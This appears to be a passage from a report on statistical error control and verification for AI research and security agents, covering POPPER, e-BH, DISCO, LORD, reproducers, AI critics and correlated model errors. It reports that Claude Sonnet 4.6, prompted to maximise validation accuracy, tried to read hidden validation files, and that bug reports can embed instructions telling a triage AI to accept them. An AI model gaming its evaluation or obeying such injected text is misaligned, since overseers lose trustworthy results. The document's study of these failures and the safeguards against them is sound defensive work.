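*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built on this principle. POPPER takes a broad claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use to signal), and tests several of its consequences. One agent designs each experiment. It sees the names of the available data tables and their columns, as well as earlier results, but not the data it has yet to use. A language model then checks that the experiment is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the code. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value, multiplies the e-values, and accepts the claim if the product reaches 10, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 10%.

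For ZAP70, the first experiment found nothing (p = 1), which halved the product from 1 to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third failed and produced no p-value. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, which is correct if the failed experiment also halved the product.

To measure false acceptances, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of each dataset so that no real relationship remained. POPPER accepted 10.3% of the false claims in a collection of 86 published hypotheses from six fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% in two sets of claims about genes, all close to the 10% limit. POPPER accepted 58–64% of the true claims. When the researchers combined the p-values with Fisher's method instead, the false acceptance rates rose to 17–31%.

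The relevance check matters because the guarantee holds only if every experiment tests a real consequence of the claim. Without the check, POPPER accepted 34% and 30% of the false gene claims. When a weak model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the system, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims in one gene set. The models in these tests date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but a poor choice of experiment would still invalidate the guarantee.

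POPPER also performed about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians on one set of gene claims, and was 9.7 times faster. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference in performance.

The 10% limit applies to each claim separately, so it is a limit on the false-alarm rate, not the false discovery rate. If only 1% of the claims were true, and a system accepted 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, fewer than 6% of the claims it accepted would be true.

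### The e-BH rule for many hypotheses

The e-BH rule, which Wang and Ramdas published in 2022, resembles the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but uses e-values to choose which hypotheses to report while controlling the FDR. With m hypotheses and a target FDR of q, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last position k where the e-value is at least m / (q × k). It then reports the hypotheses in positions 1 through k.

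With 100 hypotheses and a 10% target, m / q is 1,000. A single finding therefore needs an e-value of at least 1,000, but if there are five, each needs at least 200.

| Findings reported | E-value each needs | P-value each needs if converted (κ = 0.5) | P-value each needs under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00000625 | 0.005 |
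| 10 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.01 |

Suppose the six largest e-values are 2,000, 900, 450, 260, 210 and 90. The fifth is above its threshold of 200 and the sixth is below its threshold of 167, so the rule reports the five largest if no later e-value passes. If the fifth were 150, the rule would report the four largest, because 260 is above the fourth threshold of 250.

To prove this, suppose the rule reports k findings. Each has an e-value, e, of at least m / (q × k), so its share of the list, 1/k, is at most q × e / m. Adding these shares over the false findings gives a false share of at most q / m times the total of their e-values. There are at most m sound hypotheses and their e-values average at most 1, so the expected false share is at most q.

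e-BH needs no correction for dependence because averages add up in the same way whether or not the errors are related. That suits an agent whose mistakes come in groups. However, the table shows that e-BH is stricter for a single round of testing, where five findings need converted p-values 800 times smaller than under Benjamini-Hochberg. The requirement is easier to meet over several rounds because the e-values multiply. Three rounds with p-values of 0.0025 give e-values of 10 each, for a product of 1,000.

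The proof also treats m as fixed. An agent that decides as it goes how many hypotheses to test must set an upper limit beforehand and use it as m. If it allows for 30 hypotheses but tests only 10, a lone finding needs an e-value of 300 instead of 100.

### DISCO: finding patterns in a model's behaviour

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed an algorithm called DISCO to avoid correcting for hypotheses that the agent never tests. DISCO looks for behaviours in a generative model. They define a behaviour as a pattern that predicts the model's outputs from its inputs, so a single output doesn't count. For example, DISCO found that one of Google's image models produced more orange cats when prompts described a gentle cat than when they described an aggressive one.

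The algorithm repeats the first four steps below until it has used up its allowance of queries to the model.

1. An agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to one that is still open. The first time a hypothesis comes up, an agent fixes the statistical test and the null hypothesis before writing any queries.
2. A separate call to a language model, which sees the hypothesis and a list of earlier queries but no results, writes a batch of 20 to 50 new queries.
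3. The model under study answers them, an automatic grader scores the answers, and the fixed test gives a p-value.
4. The p-value becomes an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total. The hypothesis closes when its total reaches 50 or after three batches. In the experiments, it also closed if the total fell below 0.99.
5. At the end, e-BH picks the findings, with m equal to the number of hypotheses that the agent actually tested.

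Using the actual number of hypotheses tested, m, in the last step would normally break the proof, because m depends on the e-values if the agent opens new hypotheses whenever the current one looks weak. DISCO therefore shows the agent that picks hypotheses only a label for each total: low, middling or high. Once the label is known, m carries no further information about the exact total.

The guarantee also requires the p-values of false hypotheses to follow a known distribution, which the researchers arrange by adding a little randomness to them. In addition, earlier queries must not affect how the model under study answers later ones. An ordinary fixed model meets this condition, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations would not.

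Even then, a false pattern may reach a total of 50 by luck. For a nominal target of q, the FDR is at most

q × A + M × P,

where A is the largest average total of a false pattern that stays below the closing level, M is the most hypotheses the agent could test, and P is the chance that a false pattern reaches that level. In one of the paper's examples, q is 5%, A is 0.75, M is 30 and P is 0.0026, so the limit is about 12%. Raising the closing level to 200 and changing κ brings it down to 5.2%. In the experiments, the researchers calculated a tighter limit after each run. It holds the FDR to 10% provided that no false pattern reached 50, and the chance that one did was at most about 4% on average for text and 2% for images.

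### Five tasks and a replication test

The experiments covered five kinds of behaviour:

- whether a model writes longer recipes in French than in English for a given dish
- when it answers without hedging words
- which coat colours it gives cats when the prompt names none
- when it draws people as right-handed
- which half-finished patterns it can complete symmetrically

No list of a model's true behaviours exists, so the researchers tried to replicate every reported pattern with 100 new queries. They counted a pattern as a true discovery if its new p-value was 0.05 or less. Their main estimate of the FDR used all the replication p-values. About half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the number of patterns above 0.5 estimates how many are false.

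They compared DISCO with five methods in which agents relied on their own judgement. The simplest asked the model to describe its own behaviour. The most elaborate, an investigator agent, kept a research log and used it to plan further queries. The FDRs of 40% to 95% given earlier for these methods are averages over all the tasks. On single tasks, the FDRs ranged from 8% to 100%. In one case, a model's description of itself led to the claim that it completed complex patterns correctly less than 90% of the time. In the replication, it got 99 out of 100 right.

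Adding e-BH meant using half the queries to find hypotheses and half to test them. This brought the average FDR near or below the 10% target, but it reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

| Method | True discoveries per run (text) | FDR (text) | True discoveries per run (images) | FDR (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Self-description with e-BH | 0.5 | 1% | 2.4 | 19% |
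| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Batch-by-batch testing with a preset m | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

On average, DISCO made more true discoveries than even the agents with no error control. It made about 60–70% more true discoveries than the preset-m method, which is the most informative comparison because preset-m also tests hypotheses batch by batch but must set its limit in advance.

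DISCO's lead over the judgement-based agents is harder to interpret. Those agents could report only a limited number of patterns, and they averaged 7.5 per run on nearly every task, which suggests that they usually reached the limit. A higher limit might have produced more true discoveries, along with more false ones. DISCO also did worse than some of these agents on two tests. On the symmetry task, it made about one true discovery per run, against 2.3 for the investigator agent. When GPT-4o ran the recipe search, DISCO made 3.1, against 4.3 for an agent that sampled each query several times.

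Some results with e-BH were well above the target, including 29% for self-description on the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suspect that those agents sometimes proposed hypotheses that no test could properly check. The replication used the same agent and model as the search, so it can miss errors that occur in both. For example, a grader that mistakes left hands for right ones would probably do so both times.

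A simpler rule, which reports any hypothesis whose total reaches 10, did nearly as well on these tasks. It limits the error rate for each hypothesis but not the FDR, though its measured FDR was about 1%. In a simulated search where real patterns were very rare, the same rule exceeded its FDR target at every level tried. An exhaustive search for rare problems is more like the simulation than like these tasks.

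### An error budget for tests that arrive one at a time

DISCO reports nothing until it has used all its queries, but an agent that monitors incoming records may need to decide on each hypothesis immediately, without knowing how many will follow. Online FDR methods handle this by keeping a budget of permitted error. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back.

Sargsyan uses a version of a method called LORD. For a target q, the agent starts with a budget of W₀, which is less than q. The p-value threshold for test number t is

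γₜ × W₀ + (q − W₀) × (the sum of γₜ₋ₛ over every earlier discovery s),

where the γ values are fixed fractions that shrink over time and add up to at most 1. The first term spends the starting budget and the second spends what past discoveries earned. In Sargsyan's illustration, q is 5% and W₀ is 0.5%.

| Test | P-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No |
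| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | No |

The first discovery raises the threshold about ninefold, and the failure that follows lowers it again. A later variant, LORD++, is less strict because it limits the reward to q − W₀ only for the first discovery and gives the full q for each one after that.

With these settings, an agent that had made no discoveries would face a threshold of about 0.000002 at its 100th test and 0.0000002 at its 1,000th. It should therefore test its most promising hypotheses first, before the threshold falls.

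In Sargsyan's simulation, where the fixed threshold had an FDR of 41%, 200 of the 2,000 hypotheses were real effects. The fixed threshold found 128 of them (64%). LORD found 58 (29%), with fewer than one false discovery per run on average. LORD's FDR was 1.1%, well below the 5% target, so it missed more real effects than the target required.

LORD assumes that the p-values of sound items are independent of the others. An agent that repeats one misreading across many files breaks this assumption. Online versions of e-BH allow any dependence, but the user must still decide beforehand how to divide the budget among the tests.

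### Software that forces every test into the log

An error budget works only if the agent reports every test. Sargsyan's software enforces this by sending all tests through one function, which runs the experiment, compares the p-value with the current LORD threshold and updates the budget. A program that tests a hypothesis without updating the budget will not compile.

A second layer controls which data the language model's code can access. Before the model writes any code, the software generates a fixed framework for that code to run in. The model's code receives only the exploration data. The framework then loads a separate set of validation data for each hypothesis and runs the statistical test itself. Each hypothesis is therefore tested on data that no other test has used, but with 100 hypotheses, each would get about 1% of the validation data.

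Sargsyan also built a sandbox that removes the validation files from the environment where the model's code runs. To test it, Sargsyan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the exact location of the files and a prompt that rewarded only accuracy on the validation data. All 99 working programs the model wrote with this prompt tried to read the files. All of them succeeded without the sandbox, and none did inside it. The model never tried to read the files when given an ordinary prompt. The released system does not yet use the sandbox, so its protection depends on the code reading only the data it is given.

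Computer-checked proofs show that LORD controls the FDR when its thresholds do not depend on earlier discoveries. For the version that earns budget back, they show control of a closely related measure, the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. FDR control for that version relies on the written proof in the original paper.

### When the test itself is wrong

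Sargsyan's case study shows that invalid p-values can pass a strict threshold. It tested five proposed improvements to a program that classifies wines. A common test that reuses overlapping parts of the data gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's strict thresholds. With a valid test on separate data, all five p-values were between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. When there was no real difference, the first test reported a significant one 37% of the time and the valid test 4.9% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

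The valid test could still detect real improvements. On a larger dataset, the same system found all three real improvements and rejected both useless changes.

Agents often choose the wrong statistical test when nobody specifies one. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) measured this with 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset but no method, and the agent must return a p-value and a decision. Experts checked the reference answers. In one task, a few extreme tumour samples created an apparent link between two measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values but still used a method sensitive to them, and reported a link. A rank-based method found no link.

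The researchers also trained their own agent, Fisher-R1, on 8,642 synthetic tasks with known answers. It first learned from worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded it mostly for how close its p-value was to the correct one. The results below are for the harder tasks, which needed more careful methods or contained flawed data.

| Model | Correct decision | Correct decision and accurate p-value |
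|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Fisher-R1 (14 billion parameters) | 65.8% | 33.0% |

On the easier tasks, GPT-5.4 did better than Fisher-R1, making the correct decision 92.9% of the time against 87.4%. Specialised training evidently helps a small model a lot, but even the best agent got an accurate p-value on only a third of the hard tasks. Accurate p-values matter more than correct decisions for FDR methods, because their thresholds are often far below 0.05. Newer general models may do better.

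A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 failed 213 of the 425 tasks in one run. It set up the wrong analysis in 78 of those and mishandled flawed data in 65. Miao and colleagues found no failure caused by arithmetic alone. Each task involves a single hypothesis, so the results do not show whether agents would correct for testing many.

### Leaked data and patterns that depend on the prompt

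Data can leak even if no one opens a forbidden file. POPPER's guarantee assumes that its agents' training was independent of the data they test. That is hard to establish for public biology databases, because a language model may have been trained on papers based on them. If its training data included a striking result from one analysis of a gene, an agent can propose that same analysis, and the test then confirms a result that was in effect already available to the agent. Public datasets can also leak in Sargsyan's sandbox, because a program can load them from a standard library instead of from the hidden file.

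A pattern can also pass a valid test and still hold for only one way of prompting. Madras and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond the setup that generated the prompts. For example, a link between gentle cats and orange fur may appear when a language model writes long, detailed image requests but disappear when users type three words. The replication test would not reveal this, because it generates its prompts in the same way.

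The choice of prompt can create false findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies research that uses language models to label text, distinguishes this problem from p-hacking because a different model or prompt changes the data itself rather than how someone analyses it. The two risks add up. An agent that tries ten prompts and keeps the one that shows a pattern has run ten tests, even if its log records only one. Testing a claim about a model's general behaviour therefore requires new prompts from a different source, as well as new outputs.

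A person or program has to check directly whether two clauses in a lease conflict, because the clauses exist only once and there is no fresh data to test them on.

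## Checking candidates before a person sees them

Statistical rules set how much evidence a candidate needs. For a claim about a particular file or contract, that evidence has to come from checking the claim itself. A verifier can check every candidate and send a reviewer only those that pass.

The earlier search of a million transcripts produced 90 true candidates and 9,999 false ones. A verifier that keeps 95% of the true candidates and 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 true and 100 false. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 46%, and the review would take about 93 hours instead of 5,045.

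A second verifier with the same rates and independent errors would leave 81 true candidates and one false one, a precision of 99%. If it repeated the first verifier's decisions, precision would stay at 46%. Most real pairs of verifiers probably fall in between. The table assumes that the second verifier copies the first one's decision on some share of the candidates and judges the rest independently.

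| Share of decisions copied | True candidates left | False candidates left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 82 | 11 | 88% |
| 50% | 83 | 50 | 62% |
| 100% | 86 | 100 | 46% |

Copying 10% of the decisions, instead of making them all independently, leaves eleven times as many false findings. The strongest checks therefore depend as little as possible on a language model's judgement. The next table lists four kinds of check, from strongest to weakest.

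| Check | What goes in | What it decides | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducer or planted secret | A test that anyone can run, or a secret recovered from the target | Whether the failure really happens | The test succeeds for the wrong reason |
| Rule-based check | The candidate and a fixed rule | Whether the candidate breaks the rule | The rule is incomplete or has exceptions |
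| AI critic | The claim and its evidence | Whether the claim survives objections | The critic shares the first agent's misreading |
| Vote among repeated runs | Several answers to the same question | Which answer is most common | The runs share a mistake, or only one of them notices a real problem |

### Reproducers and planted secrets

Besides the four details described earlier, the Ethereum Foundation's security team requires its agents to record, for every candidate, a reproducer and a key for recognising duplicates. Baxevanis explains that a candidate becomes a finding only if the reproducer makes the real code fail for someone who did not write the reproducer, however persuasive the write-up is.

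A reproducer can still mislead, and the team keeps meeting the same three problems:

- The program crashes only in a debug build, a version that developers use for testing. In the version that people actually run, the number that caused the crash simply wraps around and nothing happens.
- The reproducer sets up an internal value by hand that no outside input could produce, because the program rejects such inputs earlier.
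- In formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check code, the agent proves a statement that is true whatever the code does, or one that is weaker than the property that matters.

Agents write these useless tests as quickly and confidently as sound ones, so Baxevanis argues that the safeguards must be automatic too. Running every reproducer on the released version catches the debug crashes, and requiring each one to start from input an attacker controls catches the impossible values. To test a suspicious proof, a team can deliberately break the code. If the proof still goes through, it does not cover the property the team cares about.

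The foundation then asks whether a real attacker can reach each surviving candidate's flaw in a normal configuration, and how the cost of the attack compares with the damage to the network. A working reproducer doesn't establish either, which is how curl could receive 45 findings with reproducers and accept only five as security flaws. The team also compares candidates with a list of known, fixed and rejected issues, because agents otherwise keep rediscovering the same closed issues.

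A planted secret can test whether an agent's reported break-in is real. Someone hides a long random string where only a successful break-in should be able to reach it, such as in a protected file, and ordinary code checks whether the agent returns that string. Nobody can guess the string, so a false success requires some other leak, such as a copy in a log that anyone can read. But the searcher must control the target to plant the string, and the method detects only flaws that expose data, so it misses a flaw that just crashes a server.

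Both methods can reject real flaws. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that search for software flaws. MDASH submitted inputs that triggered 88.45% of the 1,507 known flaws in CyberGym, a public benchmark. In some of the failures, it had built a sound input but formatted it for the wrong testing tool, so the benchmark rejected it.

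Flaws that depend on timing are also hard to reproduce. One of the Windows flaws that MDASH helped find appears only if two operations collide within a very short interval, so a correct reproducer might fail many times before it worked. Baxevanis adds that a single agent session often misses flaws that arise from several valid steps in the wrong order. The foundation has its agents suggest which sequences to try, and an ordinary testing program runs them.

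### Rule-based checks

When a candidate can't be tested by running code, a program may still be able to check it with a fixed rule. For example, it can add up a column of figures or confirm that a clause the agent quoted appears on the cited page. The rule gives the same answer every time, regardless of how the agent explained its claim.

*AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an AI system that simulates how the internal structure of materials changes. Its last stage checks each result against physical laws, such as the rate at which a structure should grow. It accepted 15 of 25 benchmark runs. Some of the ten it rejected had finished normally and produced plausible figures that broke those laws, so a person looking only for error messages would have accepted them.

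Passing such a check means only that the result broke none of the chosen rules. A simulation can obey every listed law and still use the wrong starting temperature. Rules also reject legitimate exceptions. For example, a rule that a lease must state the same deposit throughout would flag every lease with a valid amendment changing the deposit.

If no one can write down the right answer, a program can compare several independent attempts at it. Ethereum runs on several separately written programs that should all process a transaction in the same way. *Trust No Single Witness* (Shastry), a set of slides from the Ethereum Foundation's security team, counts any disagreement between these programs as a bug, but the disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. The official specification can't always settle the question, because it is incomplete and sometimes mistaken. If all the programs misread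 the specification in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error.

### AI critics

An AI critic receives a claim with its evidence and tries to refute it. This works for almost any kind of claim, including those that no program can test, but the verdict is again a model's opinion.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, found that a critic agent can object to sound proofs and also miss errors. The critic objected to sound proofs because they used a different convention or were not general enough. When a critic fails to refute a claim, this shows only that its attempts failed. If the critic and the agent that wrote the proof both accept the same faulty step, the error goes unnoticed.

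This limits how much a team can conclude from a debate between agents. In MDASH, some agents argue for and against each candidate, and Microsoft treats a candidate as more credible when the opposing agent cannot refute it. That is reasonable if the agents miss different errors, but *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) points out that debating agents usually run on the same model, and that a model criticising its own work may repeat the claim without adding evidence.

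Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, one of the more detailed accounts of a critic in daily use, describes how the company triages outside reports of flaws in its products. An agent analyses each report in eight stages. In the most important stage, it assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether the attack would give them anything they don't already have. A separate critic then reads the original report and forms its own view before it sees the first agent's analysis. If the critic disagrees with the first agent's conclusion, the system stops and shows both views to an engineer.

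The critic reads the report first because wording can sway judgement. In early versions, the system adopted the reporter's language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. During testing, the critic caught problems such as inflated severity in roughly 15% of cases.

On 764 old reports, the system agreed with the decisions of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reports were valid. If the engineers had rejected 80% of them, a system that rejected everything would have scored 80%. Precision is more informative, and on a sample of 300 reports it rose from 52% to 68% over five rounds of adjustment. Even after that, engineers had rejected about a third of the reports the system accepted.

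Elastic also refined the system's rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports. The 764 reports probably came from that history, so agreement may be lower on new reports. Elastic itself says performance on new reports is what matters.

Elastic's most useful addition was to give its agents a record of how often engineers had accepted each type of report. Some types had acceptance rates below 10% and others above 50%, and the system now requires stronger evidence for types that engineers rarely accept. Other rules describe features that outsiders often mistake for flaws. For example, publishing source code is not a leak when the product is open source.

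The analysis rejects about 70% of reports before the reproduction stage. When the system tries to reproduce a flaw, it succeeds about half the time. Many of the failures involve either an old version of the product or behaviour that is normal in the reporter's configuration. Processing a typical report costs about $2, whereas a senior engineer would take 30 to 60 minutes to do the same work. An engineer still makes the final decision on each report.

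A stranger can also write instructions into a report that tell the AI to accept it or raise its severity, a risk that an agent's own candidates usually don't carry. The critic reads the same text, so it can be misled too. Elastic therefore doesn't let its agents accept a report, pay a bounty or reply to the sender.

### Votes among repeated runs

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This reduces random errors. If each run has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a false candidate, and the errors are independent, a majority of three runs accepts it only 2.8% of the time. But if the model always misreads a particular false candidate, all three runs accept it.

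Voting works much better for judging candidates that have already been found than for finding them. Each run in Heelan's test had an 8% chance of finding the flaw, so a rule that at least two of three runs must report it would keep it only 1.8% of the time. A majority rule would also have discarded most of the correct findings in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, where repeated runs rarely found the same error. A team can avoid this by collecting everything that any run flags and then having several runs judge each candidate.

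Even then, a model may not recognise its own best answer. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two families of leading models on 86 competition mathematics problems. The models produced the correct answer at least once in eight attempts far more often than they picked it out by their own judgement. Jain reports that this gap widened as the models became more capable.

### How often models make the same mistakes

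Recent measurements suggest that using a different model for each check makes errors more independent, but by less than one might expect. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, for example, uses one model to search for flaws and a different one to validate them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large sets of test questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time. Matching wrong answers were more common when the models came from the same developer, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even with models from other developers. Upgrading both verifiers may therefore reduce their mistakes but increase the share they have in common.

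*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on votes between models. It found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote lost many of those answers because the other models shared a mistake.

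The choice of models can greatly affect how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, counting only pairs of answers in which at least one was wrong. Across four example pairs of models on a set of hard science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

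Models' confidence doesn't reliably reveal the errors they share. In a small test of GPT and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that both families were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. All four models missed six of the 46 questions. The sample was too small to show that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so this is weaker evidence than the larger studies provide.

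In these tests, models answered questions, which is a different task from judging candidates, so a team can't put the 87% or the 46.5% directly into the table of copied decisions. Also, two verifiers that wrongly accept the same candidate necessarily make the same mistake, because a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer. A team needs to know how often its second verifier accepts a false candidate that the first has already accepted. It can measure this on candidates that people have judged, and choose the pair of models with the lowest rate.

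### Combining the checks in practice

MDASH applies several of these checks in order. Its agents first map the code and the ways an attacker might approach it, then propose candidates. Other agents debate each candidate, a later stage merges duplicates, and a final stage tries to build an input that triggers the flaw. Teams can add knowledge that a general model lacks. For one Windows component, Microsoft wrote an extension that builds valid log files, because many candidates looked interesting but nobody could prove them without such files.

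Microsoft tested MDASH on a practice driver with 21 planted flaws, which the company uses in job interviews and has never published. In a single run, MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

This result is impressive, but it came from one run on a small program full of flaws. With 21 correct reports and no false ones, the true precision on similar code could be as low as 84%. Real Windows code has far fewer flaws for its size, so a search has many more chances to raise a false alarm for each real flaw.

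Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 96% of 28 past flaws in one and all seven in the other. These tests counted only known flaws that the system found again, so they provide no evidence about false alarms. Microsoft had built the agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, which may have made these flaws easier to find. The 16 new flaws that the system helped Microsoft's researchers find by May 2026 are better evidence that it works on real code.

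Later in the year, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried the system on other people's software. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the findings became reports. The rest included duplicates as well as false alarms, so this percentage doesn't measure precision.

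People did much of the checking in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. The maintainers received fewer and better reports because Microsoft's staff had done work the maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

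By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. That is 56% fixed, compared with 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. But the six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund, and the reports they received came with proposed fixes, so better checking may explain only part of the difference. Among the six, a maintainer of ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and a maintainer of Netty said that fixing flaws was now the bottleneck.

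### Claims that cannot be run

Unlike software, a medical report can't be tested by running it. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI proofreading on 1,000 real radiology reports, 250 each from X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The target errors included findings on the wrong side of the body and measurements that didn't match.

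The study compared three arrangements. In the first, OpenAI's o3 looked for possible errors and checked them in a single prompt. The second added a small, cheap model that removed headers and other material outside the findings before o3 read the report. The third kept that step but used one o3 prompt to list possible errors and another to re-examine them. Two doctors judged every flagged report, and two radiologists made the final decisions.

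| Arrangement | Reports flagged | Real errors found | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 191 | 12 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| With text clean-up | 164 | 13 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| With clean-up and separate verification | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The number of false alarms for each real error fell from about 15 to 5. The three-pass version also found every error the others found, so the extra steps discarded none of those. It found 14 errors compared with 12, but that difference is too small to show that it generally finds more.

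The extra passes made the system cheaper to run because o3 had less text to read. If a radiologist takes a minute to review each flagged report, the three-pass version saves about $497 per 1,000 reports, of which only $4 is computing and the rest is radiologists' time. The real saving may be smaller because the clean-up and verification removed the easiest false alarms. Just over half of the remaining ones involved different wordings with the same clinical meaning, which probably take longer to judge.

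The study leaves some doubt about how much the verifier contributed. Kim and colleagues report 88 as both the number of candidate errors sent to the verifier and the number of reports flagged afterward, so some of the improvement may have come from asking for candidates in a separate prompt rather than from the later rejections. Precision also depended on the model, falling to 8.1% when the smaller o4-mini replaced o3. Nobody read the unflagged reports, so the number of errors that all three versions missed is unknown.

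The improvement was also much smaller than in the example at the start of this section. The three-pass version produced 41% as many false alarms as the single prompt, whereas the imaginary verifier let through only 1% of false candidates. A filter that kept 41% of the 9,999 false candidates and all 90 true ones would raise precision to only 2%. o3 is an old model and newer ones should do better, but they would need to improve greatly to match a good reproducer.

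Critics can also go wrong by changing how readily a model reaches a decision. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested pipelines in which agents propose a scientific claim, criticise it and try to disprove it. It used five leading models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, analysing artificial statistical experiments and judging whether an idea was new.

With the critics in place, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "uncertain" and rejected or set aside many true claims. In many conditions they accepted nothing, so the benchmark could not calculate a false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg's definition would set the rate to zero in those conditions, making a useless verifier look perfect. A team therefore has to report both a verifier's error rate and how many true claims it keeps.

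GPT-5.4, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim, and 75% of those it accepted were false. Since it rejected so few, about three-quarters of all the claims in that test were probably false to begin with, and the pipeline had barely filtered them. Asking models to repeatedly revise their own answers raised the false discovery rate for every model tested. The same pipeline can make one model too cautious and another too lenient, so a team has to retest the pipeline whenever it changes the model.

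One remedy is to make critics produce something that others can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each objection to come with a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failed test or an internal contradiction. A verifier judges the witness and ignores the objection if the witness doesn't hold up. The verifier therefore has a small, definite question to settle in place of part of an open-ended argument.

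A searching agent that reported a contradiction in a lease would have to quote both clauses, and a program would confirm that the quoted words appear in the document. The critic would then look for a reading under which both clauses hold and quote the text that supports it, such as an amendment dated after the original. If the critic found no such reading, the reviewer would receive the two quotations side by side. The method would still raise a false alarm if the amendment were in a letter that nobody gave to the agents.

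Claims based on old data need a different kind of check. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that the agent that produced an analysis should also try to disprove it, by testing other explanations and running checks that the conclusion would fail if it came from a flaw in the method. A result would count as complete only when accompanied by the best attempt to disprove it. This standard is sensible, but a model that overlooked an alternative explanation in its analysis may overlook it again when testing that analysis.

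### The true findings that checks discard

Every check in a chain loses some real problems. Four checks that each keep 95% of the true candidates together keep 81%, or 73 of the original 90. The loss can be greater for certain kinds of problem. At one stage, Elastic's system wrongly rejected more reports of a common type of website flaw than expected. The 300-report sample had contained too few of these reports to reveal the error.

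A check that discards some true candidates is worth running only if it removes enough false ones. In the earlier cost example, reviewing a candidate cost $25 and a confirmed violation was worth $5,000. Discarding a true candidate therefore loses $4,975, while removing a false one saves $25. To break even, a check must remove at least 199 false candidates for each true one it discards, before counting the cost of running it.

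The first verifier at the start of this section removes 9,899 false candidates and loses 4.5 true ones, or about 2,200 false candidates removed for each true one lost. This saves about $248,000 of review and loses violations worth $22,500. At Elastic's price of $0.50 to $1.15 per analysis, checking all 10,089 candidates would cost between $5,000 and $12,000, so the verifier is clearly worthwhile.

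The second, independent verifier raises precision from 46% to 99%, but only 100 false candidates remain by then. It removes 99 of them along with about 4.3 true ones, or 23 false candidates for each true one. That saves roughly $2,600 in review costs but loses violations worth more than $21,000. On these figures, the company should accept the lower precision and have people review all 186 candidates. The second verifier would pay for itself only if a violation were worth less than about $600, or if reading so many false alarms made the reviewers less reliable.

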